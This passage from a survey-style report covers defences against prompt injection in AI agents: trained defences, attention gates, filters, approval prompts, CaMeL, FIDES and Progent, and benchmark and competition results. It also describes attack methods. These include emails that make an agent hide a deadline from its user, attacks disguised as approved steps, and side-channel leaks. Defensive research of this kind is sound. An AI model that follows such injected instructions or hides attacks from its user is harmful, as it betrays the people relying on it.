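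ASIDE's own results come from single requests, and the method may not work well in agents. *Heads of Security* tried several ways of adding it to gpt-oss-20b. The resulting models largely lost the ability to call tools and completed only 10% of tasks on AgentDojo and almost none on three other agent benchmarks.

### Attention gates

*Heads of Security* changes the attention calculation instead of the starting vectors. The software labels each token as trusted, untrusted or part of the formatting. Each attention head learns gates that control how strongly tokens with one label attend to tokens with another.

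A gate is a number between 0 and 1, written σ(*g*), where *g* is learned. Before the softmax, the head adds log σ(*g*) to the token's usual score. Since the softmax raises *e* to the power of each score, this multiplies the token's weight by σ(*g*) before the head scales the weights to add up to 100%. A gate near 1 has little effect, and a gate near 0 almost hides the token. The mask that blocks later tokens works the same way, except that it hides them completely.

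Take the earlier toy example, after the colleague has reworded the planted line, and suppose the gate is 1 for Ana's text and 0.1 for the email:

| Token | Score | Weight without gates | Gate | Weight with gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| summarise | 2 | 25% | 1 | 77% |
| Friday | 0 | 3% | 0.1 | 1% |
| budget | 0 | 3% | 0.1 | 1% |
| joke | 3 | 68% | 0.1 | 21% |

The calculation now depends on who wrote each word. If every head used these gates, the model would have trouble reading the email, so each head learns its own. Most heads learned to give relatively less attention to untrusted text, but some learned to give it more. The training examples and the loss are similar to SecAlign's. In Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers trained 46,080 parameters, compared with 349 million for SecAlign.

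They tested the gates against an attacker model that learned by trial and error to write effective injections. They trained several versions of the attacker, each against a different target, and tried all of them on 100 new goals. The table gives the success rate of the best version, along with scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. In the last column, five examples with answers came before each question.

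| Model | Defence | Best attacker | Exam, no examples | Exam, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 97% | 72% | 68% |
| | SecAlign | 85% | 72% | 59% |
| | Gates | 10% | 72% | 67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 99% | 68% | 56% |
| | SecAlign | 82% | 69% | 16% |
| | Gates | 1% | 68% | 55% |

These are large improvements over SecAlign, but the 10% may be too low. An attacker trained directly against the gated model reached only 3%, less than an attacker trained against SecAlign. The researchers think it probably succeeded too rarely to learn much, so a better training method might produce a stronger attacker. Another attack, with full access to gpt-oss-20b, still reached a 50% success rate against the gates, but it needed about three times as much computing power as it did against the undefended model or SecAlign.

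In one agent benchmark, AgentDyn, the gates reduced Llama's share of completed tasks from 34% to 18% even without an attack, while SecAlign raised it to 42%. The gates also require someone to decide which text is trusted, which is difficult when a user wants the agent to follow outside instructions, such as an installation guide.

### Known patterns

The main criticism of training is that it may teach a model to recognise the attacks in its training data without teaching it to respect the source of an instruction. Wu and colleagues found signs of this when they trained Llama 2 13B on examples that included attacks. With markers around the data, the model resisted 99% of attacks that came at the end of the data, as those in its training had, but only 83% when the hostile text came at both the beginning and the end. A model trained without any attacks resisted about 51% in both cases. Training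 on attacks helped a great deal, but part of the benefit depended on where the attack appeared.

Wang and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5 supports the same conclusion, since hierarchy training made that model less sensitive to the source of a suspicious sentence.

However, memorising attacks cannot explain all the gains. SecAlign trained models on two simple kinds of attack, and they still stopped most injections that automated searches found. OpenAI's first hierarchy model improved on types of attack that were missing from its training data, and ASIDE's models improved without any attacks in their training data. What models learn in training seems to carry over to new attacks, but the protection weakens as attacks differ more from the training examples, which is why adaptive tests have broken several of these defences.

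SecAlign also seems to have taught its models a shortcut that has little to do with sources. They may have learned to answer whichever request comes first, because SecAlign's training inputs always put the real task before the injected one. The exam scores in the table above fell sharply when five examples preceded each question, even though the researchers had marked all the text as trusted. *Heads of Security* reports that the Llama model often answered one of the examples and ignored the final question.

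Longer conversations caused similar problems. In one test, after a question about Thai food, the SecAlign version of Llama wrote a recipe for Pad Thai even though the new input specified chocolate chip cookies. When the user then asked why it is a bad idea to give a mouse a cookie, the model said it was getting back to cooking and continued the recipe.

The gated model was trained on the same examples but did not show this problem. Its training could change only how attention moves between labelled groups of text, so the gates have no effect when all the text has the same label. The researchers acknowledge that more varied training examples might also prevent the shortcut.

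### Suspicion of legitimate text

A defence can also make a model refuse too many harmless requests. OpenAI tested for this with IH-Challenge, a later set of training exercises for the instruction hierarchy. After training on them, GPT-5 Mini handled conflicts between system and user messages correctly 95% of the time, up from 84%. Its score for avoiding unnecessary refusals rose from 0.79 to 1.00 on OpenAI's own test and fell from 0.91 to 0.90 on another. But its win rate against an older model in ordinary chats fell from 71% to 66%, and its preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. So hierarchy training need not cause more refusals, though it may make a model slightly less pleasant to use. Wu and colleagues found that segment embeddings made one model about 10% more likely to answer harmless requests and two others slightly less likely.

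More capable models can make a different mistake by seeing prompt injections where there are none. Bao reports that in OpenAI's safety tests, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna sometimes mistook obstacles OpenAI had placed there for prompt injections. OpenAI treats this mainly as a problem for interpreting the tests, but a model could make the same mistake with a real warning from the software it is using.

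Legitimate instructions are especially hard to handle when a user has delegated some decisions. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) gave an agent an email tool and told it to act on an incoming message only when the user had authorised this or company policy allowed it. They compared Llama 3.3 70B with its SecAlign version. When the user had given broad permission, both correctly sent an email over 97% of the time. When the permission was narrow, the ordinary Llama wrongly sent one about half the time, and the SecAlign version showed no better judgement. The researchers suggest that SecAlign's training may have suppressed responses to typical injection wording, or taught the model never to act on outside text.

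They also asked both models to report suspicious content. Neither sent an unauthorised email, but the SecAlign version reported less. The attention gates had a similar effect on gpt-oss-20b, which flagged 11% of injected emails without the gates and 3% with them. *Heads of Security* reports that the model flagged 28% when only the gates that increase attention to untrusted text were kept, and that it still followed fewer than 1% of the injections. A model can therefore resist an injection without telling Ana that her colleague tried one, and training it only to resist can make it report fewer attempts.

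## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Training makes injections less likely to work, but no method so far stops all of them. Developers can also assume that some injections will succeed, and build the surrounding software to limit the damage. The simplest defences screen incoming text or ask a person to approve each action. Stricter ones restrict which actions the software will carry out, whatever the model outputs.

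### Filters

A text filter is a separate program, usually a small language model, that reads incoming text before the agent does and blocks anything that looks like an injection. Developers can add one without changing the agent. Filters catch many familiar attacks but do much worse on text unlike their training data. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, tested three filters on the AgentDojo benchmark, including a newer version of Meta's Prompt-Guard. All three missed many injections and flagged many harmless tool results. One halted the agent whenever it flagged something, so each false alarm ended the user's task.

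A guard model used as a filter is itself a language model, so hostile text can deceive it too, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Some hostile text, like the EchoLeak email, also contains little for a filter to detect.

### Confirmation prompts

The software can ask the user to approve any risky action before the agent takes it, instead of judging the text. Google added such confirmation requests after the calendar-invitation study, but they work only if people read them.

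Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask before running most commands. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the longer plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests they review requests more carefully when the requests are rare and substantial.

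Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did not know which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been less careful than usual because none of their own files were at stake, but that doesn't readily explain the decline.

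In August 2026 Anthropic made a classifier called auto mode the default reviewer on most of its individual and team plans. It did better than the inattentive reviewer it replaces, blocking 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. However, those commands were not injections, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples built to expose its weaknesses, it missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

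An attacker can also wear down a human reviewer by triggering repeated approval requests. Aljumaily (2026) simulated this in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* and found that human approval failed unless fixed rules backed it up or the software capped the number of requests in each task. The simulation relied on assumptions about how defences weaken under repeated attack, so it does not show how quickly real people give in.

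### Powers that are dangerous together

Developers can avoid relying on anyone's attention by limiting what the agent is able to do. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three powers that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside world

Ana's assistant has all three if it can read her inbox and send email, because any stranger can write to her. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft. Users can also combine all three by accident when they connect tools from several suppliers, and then no single supplier can prevent it. Even a single tool can have all three, as GitHub's official MCP server did when it could read public issues, open private repositories and publish proposed code changes.

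Willison generally recommends removing an agent's ability to send data out, because the agent remains useful without it. OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison welcomed the setting in June 2026 because it does not depend on a model's judgement. OpenAI warns that an injection can still make an answer less accurate.

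Blocking every route by which an agent can leak data is hard. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only a list of approved domains, but the list included Anthropic's own, and researchers showed that an attacker could use that domain to receive stolen files. Claude's web tool opened only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, with an exception for links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a website that exploited this exception, and he learned a user's name, home city and employer from the sequence of links that Claude followed. Anthropic has since removed the exception.

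Software can also enforce the trifecta rule during a task. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, which can let an agent read any file but block an outgoing email influenced by both untrusted input and sensitive data. None of five attacks succeeded against this rule, while all five succeeded when the only defence was a warning in the prompt. The contrast is large, but five trials are too few to estimate a success rate.

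Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends Willison's idea. Within one session, an unsupervised agent may have at most two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input (A), it can reach sensitive systems or private data (B), and it can change something or communicate externally (C). Property C is broader than external communication in Willison's version because it includes actions such as deleting a file or making a payment, even if no data leaves.

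| Agent | Properties | Restriction on the third |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | A and B | A person confirms bookings and payments, and the agent cannot visit addresses it made up |
| Web researcher | A and C | The browser has no logged-in accounts, and the agent gets little private information |
| Internal coding agent | B and C | The agent reads only material from approved authors |

An agent's permissions can sometimes change during a session. For example, an agent could research something on the web, permanently lose the ability to communicate externally, and then gain access to internal systems.

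The rule is easy to apply when designing an agent, but it addresses only the most serious outcomes. A web research agent with properties A and C could still submit spam through online forms. Many people also want an email assistant with all three properties. Meta would require supervision, such as human approval, which brings back the problem of inattentive users. A more precise defence would track each piece of data through the task, so the agent could read a stranger's email and still send one of its own.

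### CaMeL

Some designs give partial protection by fixing the agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted. In an example that Willison (2025) discusses in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, whom they name. The assistant first commits to two steps, reading the calendar and emailing the boss. A hostile calendar entry can then corrupt the body of the email, but it can't change the recipient or add a step.

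This works because the user named the recipient. Often the agent has to find such details in outside text, and for these cases Willison proposed in 2023 using two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never sees untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model stores its answers under labels such as "summary 1", and the privileged model can use the labels without seeing the answers.

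In this design, an injection cannot change the plan, but it can change a value that the plan uses, such as an email address. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found this gap and, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), presented a system called CaMeL to close it. Willison (2025) explains how CaMeL works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

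CaMeL's privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. These records are called capabilities. If the program calculates one value from another, the new value inherits the record. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the records against a security policy.

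Suppose Ana asks her assistant to send her notes from Thursday's meeting to Ravi, whose address is in his last message. The privileged model sees only her request, and writes something like this:

```
message = get_last_message(sender="Ravi")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Ravi's email address", message)
notes = get_file("Thursday notes")
send_email(to=address, attachment=notes)
```

Ravi's message quotes an email in which a stranger has hidden a line telling AI assistants to report a different address. The quarantined model follows the instruction.

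| Step | Result | Record | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the message | Ravi's text and the stranger's | Untrusted, because outsiders wrote it | Always allowed |
| Find the address | The stranger's address | Untrusted, because it came from the message | Allowed, since the model has no tools |
| Get the notes | Ana's file | Trusted and private | Allowed |
| Send the email | Nothing sent yet | The recipient is untrusted | Stop and ask Ana |

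The injection has deceived a model, but the interpreter stops the action at the last step. With only the two models, the software would have sent the notes to the stranger.

The interpreter can't detect that the address is false. It would also label Ravi's real address untrusted, because that came from the same message. If Ana's policy allows email to her existing contacts, email to a genuine address in her contacts would go through without her approval. Otherwise she has to check the address herself, and she could approve a convincing imitation by mistake. But CaMeL prompts her to approve a particular recipient before the email is sent, which is easier to judge than a long series of routine requests.

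### What CaMeL guarantees and what it costs

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add steps to the plan, and that the interpreter won't pass a value to a tool if the value's record violates the policy. Neither guarantee depends on a model recognising an attack. Both assume that Ana's request is trustworthy, the records are correct and the policy forbids the right things. If someone tricks Ana into pasting hostile text into her request, CaMeL will treat that text as her instructions.

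Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, with no successful injections of the kind it is meant to stop. The same model without a defence completed 84%. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. Its design may offset some of this extra computation, because the quarantined model has the easier job and can be smaller. The quarantined model could also run on the user's own computer, so the company that supplies the privileged model would never see the contents of the user's email.

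Another drawback is that users have to write policies specifying which flows of data are acceptable, and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, worries about expecting this of ordinary people.

Debenedetti and colleagues also found ways to leak information from CaMeL through side channels, which reveal it without sending it directly. Suppose a program requests a public web page only if a private file contains a certain word. The request contains nothing private, but someone who sees it arrive learns that the word is in the file. The team demonstrated two side channels, one of which used errors that an attacker could trigger.

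### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft. FIDES also tracks data, but its main model can choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, as in an ordinary agent, without having to write the whole plan in advance.

FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. An integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the software combines two pieces, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. Anything made from trusted and untrusted data is untrusted, and only people allowed to read both pieces may read the result:

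{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}.

FIDES then applies two main policies, in various combinations. One allows an action with real consequences only if untrusted data did not influence it. The other allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is on the list of permitted readers. The developer can relax the first policy for part of an action, for instance by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing an untrusted message body.

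In an ordinary agent, these policies would block too much, because once the model has read a single untrusted email, everything it does next counts as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by replacing untrusted text with a named variable. The main model can pass the variable to a tool without reading the text, or have a quarantined model answer a question about the text.

The main model's next step sometimes depends on the hidden text, as when Ana asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to her calendar. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no and show the main model only that answer. A hostile email can still cause a wrong answer, but a yes or no is too short to carry an instruction, and a policy can treat it as safe enough to act on. The software then copies the meeting details into the calendar without showing them to the main model.

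When Costa and colleagues tested GPT-4o on AgentDojo, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks turned off. With the checks on, neither agent carried out an injection that broke the policies. The difference was in how many tasks they could complete without an attack:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
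| Ordinary, with checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

FIDES did badly on travel partly because GPT-4o often misused the variables. OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons before answering, raised the travel score to 68%. Many banking tasks failed because they required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

The perfect security score depends on how the researchers labelled the data. They marked a type of field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels already matched the test's attacks. A company would have to label its data without knowing where the next attack will come from. Narisetty and colleagues add that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted.

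FIDES guarantees a property called explicit secrecy, which means that if any sequence of steps the agent carries out were rerun on data that differed only in its secrets, an outsider would see the same effects. The property does not cover what an outsider could learn from the agent's choice of steps, so side channels like CaMeL's remain possible. Closing them would require banning almost every publicly visible action after the agent has read anything secret.

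### Progent

CaMeL and FIDES both require developers to build the agent in a particular way, whereas Shi and colleagues designed Progent to work with existing agents. Progent checks each tool call before it runs and applies the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions its task requires. Companies often give an agent an employee's login and set no further limits, but as OpenAI points out in *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorised.

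Progent restricts tool calls instead of labeling data. Its policy lists the tools the agent may call and the arguments it may use. For example, a rule might let the agent send Slack messages, but only to Alice. A language model writes the policy from the user's request, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. Developers can also add permanent rules.

Suppose a user asks the agent to complete the to-do list in a certain email. At first the policy only allows the agent to find that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the policy needs more permissions. If one of those recent emails contains an injection, it may cause the policy model to add permission to forward the whole inbox.

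To tell when an update grants new permissions, Progent compares the old policy *P* with the proposed one *P*′. If *A*(*P*) is the set of all tool calls that *P* allows, Progent accepts the new policy automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

meaning that the new policy allows nothing that the old one did not. A solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, does the comparison. Any other update needs approval, so the agent's permissions can only shrink between approvals. The comparison can't tell whether a new permission is legitimate. The Slack summary and the stolen inbox both require one, and somebody has to decide.

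On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on task completion. In these runs the researchers automatically approved every new permission to imitate a careless user, so the 1.0% reflects the policy model's resistance to injections without the added protection of human review. A policy written from the request alone and never updated allowed 2.5% of attacks, and human review of every new permission reduced the rate to zero. Only 6% of updates needed a decision, so the user would make far fewer decisions than if they had to approve every action.

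| System | What it tracks | Who sets the policy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Where each value came from and who may read it | Users or developers, in advance | Outdated policies, side channels |
| FIDES | Whether data is trusted and who may read it | Developers, who also label the data | Missing labels, side channels |
| Progent | Which tools and arguments the task needs | A language model, for each task | Harmful calls that fit the rules |

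Progent does not track where an argument came from. If a rule allows email to any address, Progent will allow email to the stranger's address in Ana's example, which CaMeL would flag. Some newer systems are designed to fill this gap. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes one, Agent-Sentry, which tracks whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive arguments of a tool call.

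### Attacks that need no forbidden action

None of these systems would prevent the penguin joke. Ana asked for a summary, a model has to read the email to write it, and showing her the result is allowed. The systems also would not stop the email from making the model leave out the budget figures or give the wrong day for the meeting. Costa and colleagues describe a similar case, where one hostile email among three makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. The developer could require every outgoing message to contain only trusted content, but then the assistant could not send summaries of other people's emails.

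CaMeL and Progent are not designed to prevent this kind of harm, which can be serious when a person acts on the answer. An assistant comparing products could recommend the attacker's product, and the resulting purchase would be within the assistant's permissions.

Tasks that depend on outside instructions are also difficult. If Ana tells the assistant to do whatever her colleagues ask, untrusted text has to cause actions, and the software can only limit which ones or ask her to confirm them. Combining labels with confirmation could at least let it ask less often. In Aljumaily's simulation, a monitor that knew the task prevented all severe actions, and asking a person only when untrusted data was involved reduced the remaining harm by 62%.

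### Old principles and missing tests

Narisetty and colleagues call these defences *out-of-band*, because the checks run outside the model, where the attacker's text can't rewrite them. They trace the approach to 1970s computer security. K. J. Biba's 1977 integrity model has two rules that fit agents well. A program that reads less trustworthy data drops to that data's level of trust, and a program may not change anything at a higher level. An agent that has read a stranger's email would therefore lose the right to move Ana's money.

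A second idea, described in a 1972 study for the US Air Force, is the *reference monitor*, a component that checks every access to a protected resource. It should be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough to verify. These requirements help locate weaknesses in current systems. A side channel is a path that the monitor does not check. Progent's monitor is simple, but the language model that writes its policy is far too complex to verify.

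These principles explain why out-of-band defences might hold up better than filters, but researchers have mostly tested these defences on fixed sets of attacks. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the same kind of test once made filters and trained models look secure. When other researchers adapted their attacks to twelve of those earlier defences, most failed over 90% of the time. Out-of-band defences have not yet had an equally thorough, independent test.

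Narisetty and colleagues first tested Progent, whose developers had already tried some adaptive attacks on it. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the policy writer, and averaged three runs on part of AgentDojo. Ordinary injections succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. They then disguised the malicious action as a routine, approved step to get the policy model to permit it. This attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, possibly because the disguise also made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions.

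Progent's drawbacks were much larger here than in its developers' tests. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. The small policy model may be part of the reason, but tests on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more varied tasks, also found that both Progent and CaMeL had poorly fitted policies and blocked too much.

The low attack rate is encouraging, but it was measured on one weak model with one handwritten disguise. An attacker facing fixed rules would do better to look for ways to cause harm without breaking them, and Narisetty and colleagues have not yet tried an attack that uses only authorised actions.

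## How resistance is measured and how current models score

A low attack success rate can mean that a model resists injections well or that the attacks were weak, and telling which depends on who wrote the attacks. In a fixed benchmark, researchers run the same attacks on every model. In an adaptive test, a person or a program revises the attacks after seeing how the target responds. In a public competition, hundreds of people attack the same targets for prize money.

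### Fixed benchmarks

The tests of CaMeL, FIDES, Progent and RETA all used AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It gives an agent simulated accounts for office work, travel, banking and Slack, with tools to operate them and 97 tasks that a user might set. Each test of an attack pairs one of these tasks with an attacker's goal and puts instructions for that goal in a tool result that the agent will read. For example, a user might ask for a summary of the inbox, where one email contains an instruction to forward a security code to an outside address.

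AgentDojo's software checks separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Both can happen in the same run. Researchers also run the tasks without any attack, because an agent that does nothing would follow no injected instructions and get a perfect security score.

The AI company Reflection used an adapted version to test its first open model, Beam, in November 2026. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for eleven models on 949 pairs of tasks and goals, with one attempt at each pair. The company ran the test with and without a short warning in the developer's prompt that told the agent to treat tool output as data and ignore any instructions in it. The table shows six of the models, and its last two columns give the share of user tasks completed without the warning.

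| Model | Attack success, no warning | Attack success, with warning | Tasks done, no attack | Tasks done, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94% | 92% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 1.2% | 0.3% | 61% | 50% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 88% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% | 86% | 68% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 5.2% | 75% | 63% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 84% | 51% |

Nemotron 3 Ultra has a lower attack success rate than Beam, but it completed only 61% of tasks without an attack, so some injections probably failed because the agent was not doing much.

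The warning seems very effective for a few lines of text. It cut Inkling's rate from 43.4% to 1.1%, and Inkling completed as many ordinary tasks as before. But every run used the same attack template, in which the planted message is made to look like it came from the user, and nobody rewrote the template to get around the warning. Reflection acknowledges that the results measure resistance to this one attack only.

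The choice of tasks also affects the score. When Reflection repeated the test with the same template on tasks from AgentDyn, the attack success rate rose from 3% to 17% against a model called Muse Glimmer but fell from 18% to 10% against DeepSeek V4 Flash. The software around the model can also change the result. Reflection used its own agent software for every model, so it warns against comparing these figures with other published AgentDojo scores.

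Fixed benchmarks are easy to run and repeat, so they are useful for checking whether a new version of a model has become worse or whether a defence stops an agent from doing its job. They stop being useful for comparing models once the models score near the maximum. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that its models have reached the limit of most public injection benchmarks. It has stopped reporting one that it used for several releases because the scores no longer distinguished one model from the next.

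### Attackers who adapt

Narisetty and colleagues' warning about fixed tests draws on *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published in October 2025. They tailored an attack to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had originally reported success rates close to zero.

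Two of the 12 defences changed the prompt, much like Reflection's warning. Spotlighting marks text by its source, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Reflection's warning may therefore not protect Inkling against an attacker who has read it.

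Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with over 500 participants. Participants found successful attacks in every scenario, including those where the fixed attack had never worked. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching.

The researchers gave their automated attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken at all. They argue that nobody should call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can defeat it in a day. They also warn against using their figures to rank the 12 defences, since they tested each one on the tasks its developers had chosen.

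Real attackers often have fewer advantages than testers. Anthropic points out that they usually don't know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and that each attempt raises their risk of being detected. A high success rate in an adaptive test therefore shows that a defence can be broken, but it doesn't predict how often real attackers will break it.

A low attack success rate is harder to interpret than a high one, because the attacker may have been too weak. That is probably true of the attacker trained directly against the attention gates in *Heads of Security*.

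### The Gray Swan competition

Competitions test models against attacks devised by many people. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes, in collaboration with several AI developers and UK and US government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

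In 18 of the 41 scenarios, agents used tools such as email. In 15 they worked on code, and in eight they operated a computer through screenshots. Participants controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or part of a web page. They could see the whole conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action they had to cause.

In most scenarios, the agent also had to hide the attack from its user. In one, the user asks for a list of urgent emails. A planted email makes the agent mark a message about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Nothing in the reply looks wrong, so the user misses the deadline. A program usually checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether its final reply revealed the attack.

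Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates count all attempts, including many that participants abandoned. Participants could read the agent's reply and revise their text before submitting an attempt for judging. Of the 67,634 attempts they submitted, about 13% succeeded.

Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names so that participants would not pick targets by reputation. The comparison is still uneven because the organisers turned off reasoning for most models but left it on for three, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could also choose which scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people had a large influence on the results.

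More capable models were only slightly more resistant, if at all. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the more capable models and also the easiest to attack. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers, so an attacker may be able to develop an injection on one model and use it on another. Participants found successful attacks at a steady rate throughout.

The rules gave attackers more information than they would usually have, but only one turn to succeed. An attacker who can respond to the agent over several turns might do better.

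The results also depend on how good the participants were. OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers in its own copy of the competition's arena, and GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in far more scenarios. A model can therefore do well in a competition and still be vulnerable to attacks that the participants did not think of.

### One attempt or a hundred

In November 2025, Anthropic reported how Claude Opus 4.5 did when attackers had more than one try. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. For ten independent attempts at that rate, the formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, gives

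1 − 0.953^10 ≈ 38%.

| Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63.0% |

The formula's estimate is nearly right for ten attempts but far too high for a hundred. The formula assumes that every attempt has the same 4.7% chance of succeeding, but some scenarios are probably much easier to attack than others.

Suppose that 63% of the scenarios are vulnerable and each attempt on them succeeds 7.5% of the time, while attacks on the other 37% never succeed. The average for one attempt is then 0.63 × 7.5%, or 4.7%. For more attempts, the chance of at least one success is

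- 0.63 × (1 − 0.925^10) ≈ 34% for ten attempts
- 0.63 × (1 − 0.925^100) ≈ 63% for a hundred.

Both figures match the measurements almost exactly. This doesn't prove that the scenarios really fall into two groups, because other mixtures would fit three figures just as well. But any mixture bends the curve in the same direction. If scenario *i* has its own success rate *p*ᵢ, the overall chance of at least one success is

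1 − average of (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k*,

which can never exceed what the simple formula gives for the average rate. The attacker's extra attempts are wasted on scenarios that have already fallen or never will. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than this, because *p*ᵢ then rises from one attempt to the next.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 show this clustering. The company used Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan, to make 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer. With reasoning switched on, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one scenario. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the formula would give at least one success in about nine scenarios.

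An average over all attempts can therefore hide one badly exposed task among many safe ones. In the exposed scenario, about 15 of the 200 attempts worked, or 7.5%. For a company whose agent does that task every day, 7.5% is the relevant figure, and the 0.54% average would be misleading. Along with the attack success rate, testers now often report the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

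Attacks can succeed far more often when attackers try repeatedly. VentureBeat reports an Anthropic test from February 2026 in which a single attempt without extra safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

### Scores for recent models

Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times since 2025 and turned one of the 2026 rounds into a benchmark of 1,130 attacks from 28 new scenarios. The attacks were chosen because they worked on several models. In July 2026, Anthropic used the benchmark to compare Claude Opus 5 with earlier Anthropic models and other companies' models. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

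| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

With one attempt, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. They were less likely to succeed in fifteen attempts on Opus 5 than in one attempt on Sol.

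Anthropic ran this comparison, and its own models took the top four places. However, it tested them without extra safeguards, while the other models may have had some, which would favour its competitors. Anthropic also cautions against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the rest, because the attacks came from a competition in which participants had targeted that model. Gemini therefore faced some attacks developed against it, while the rest faced only attacks developed against other models.

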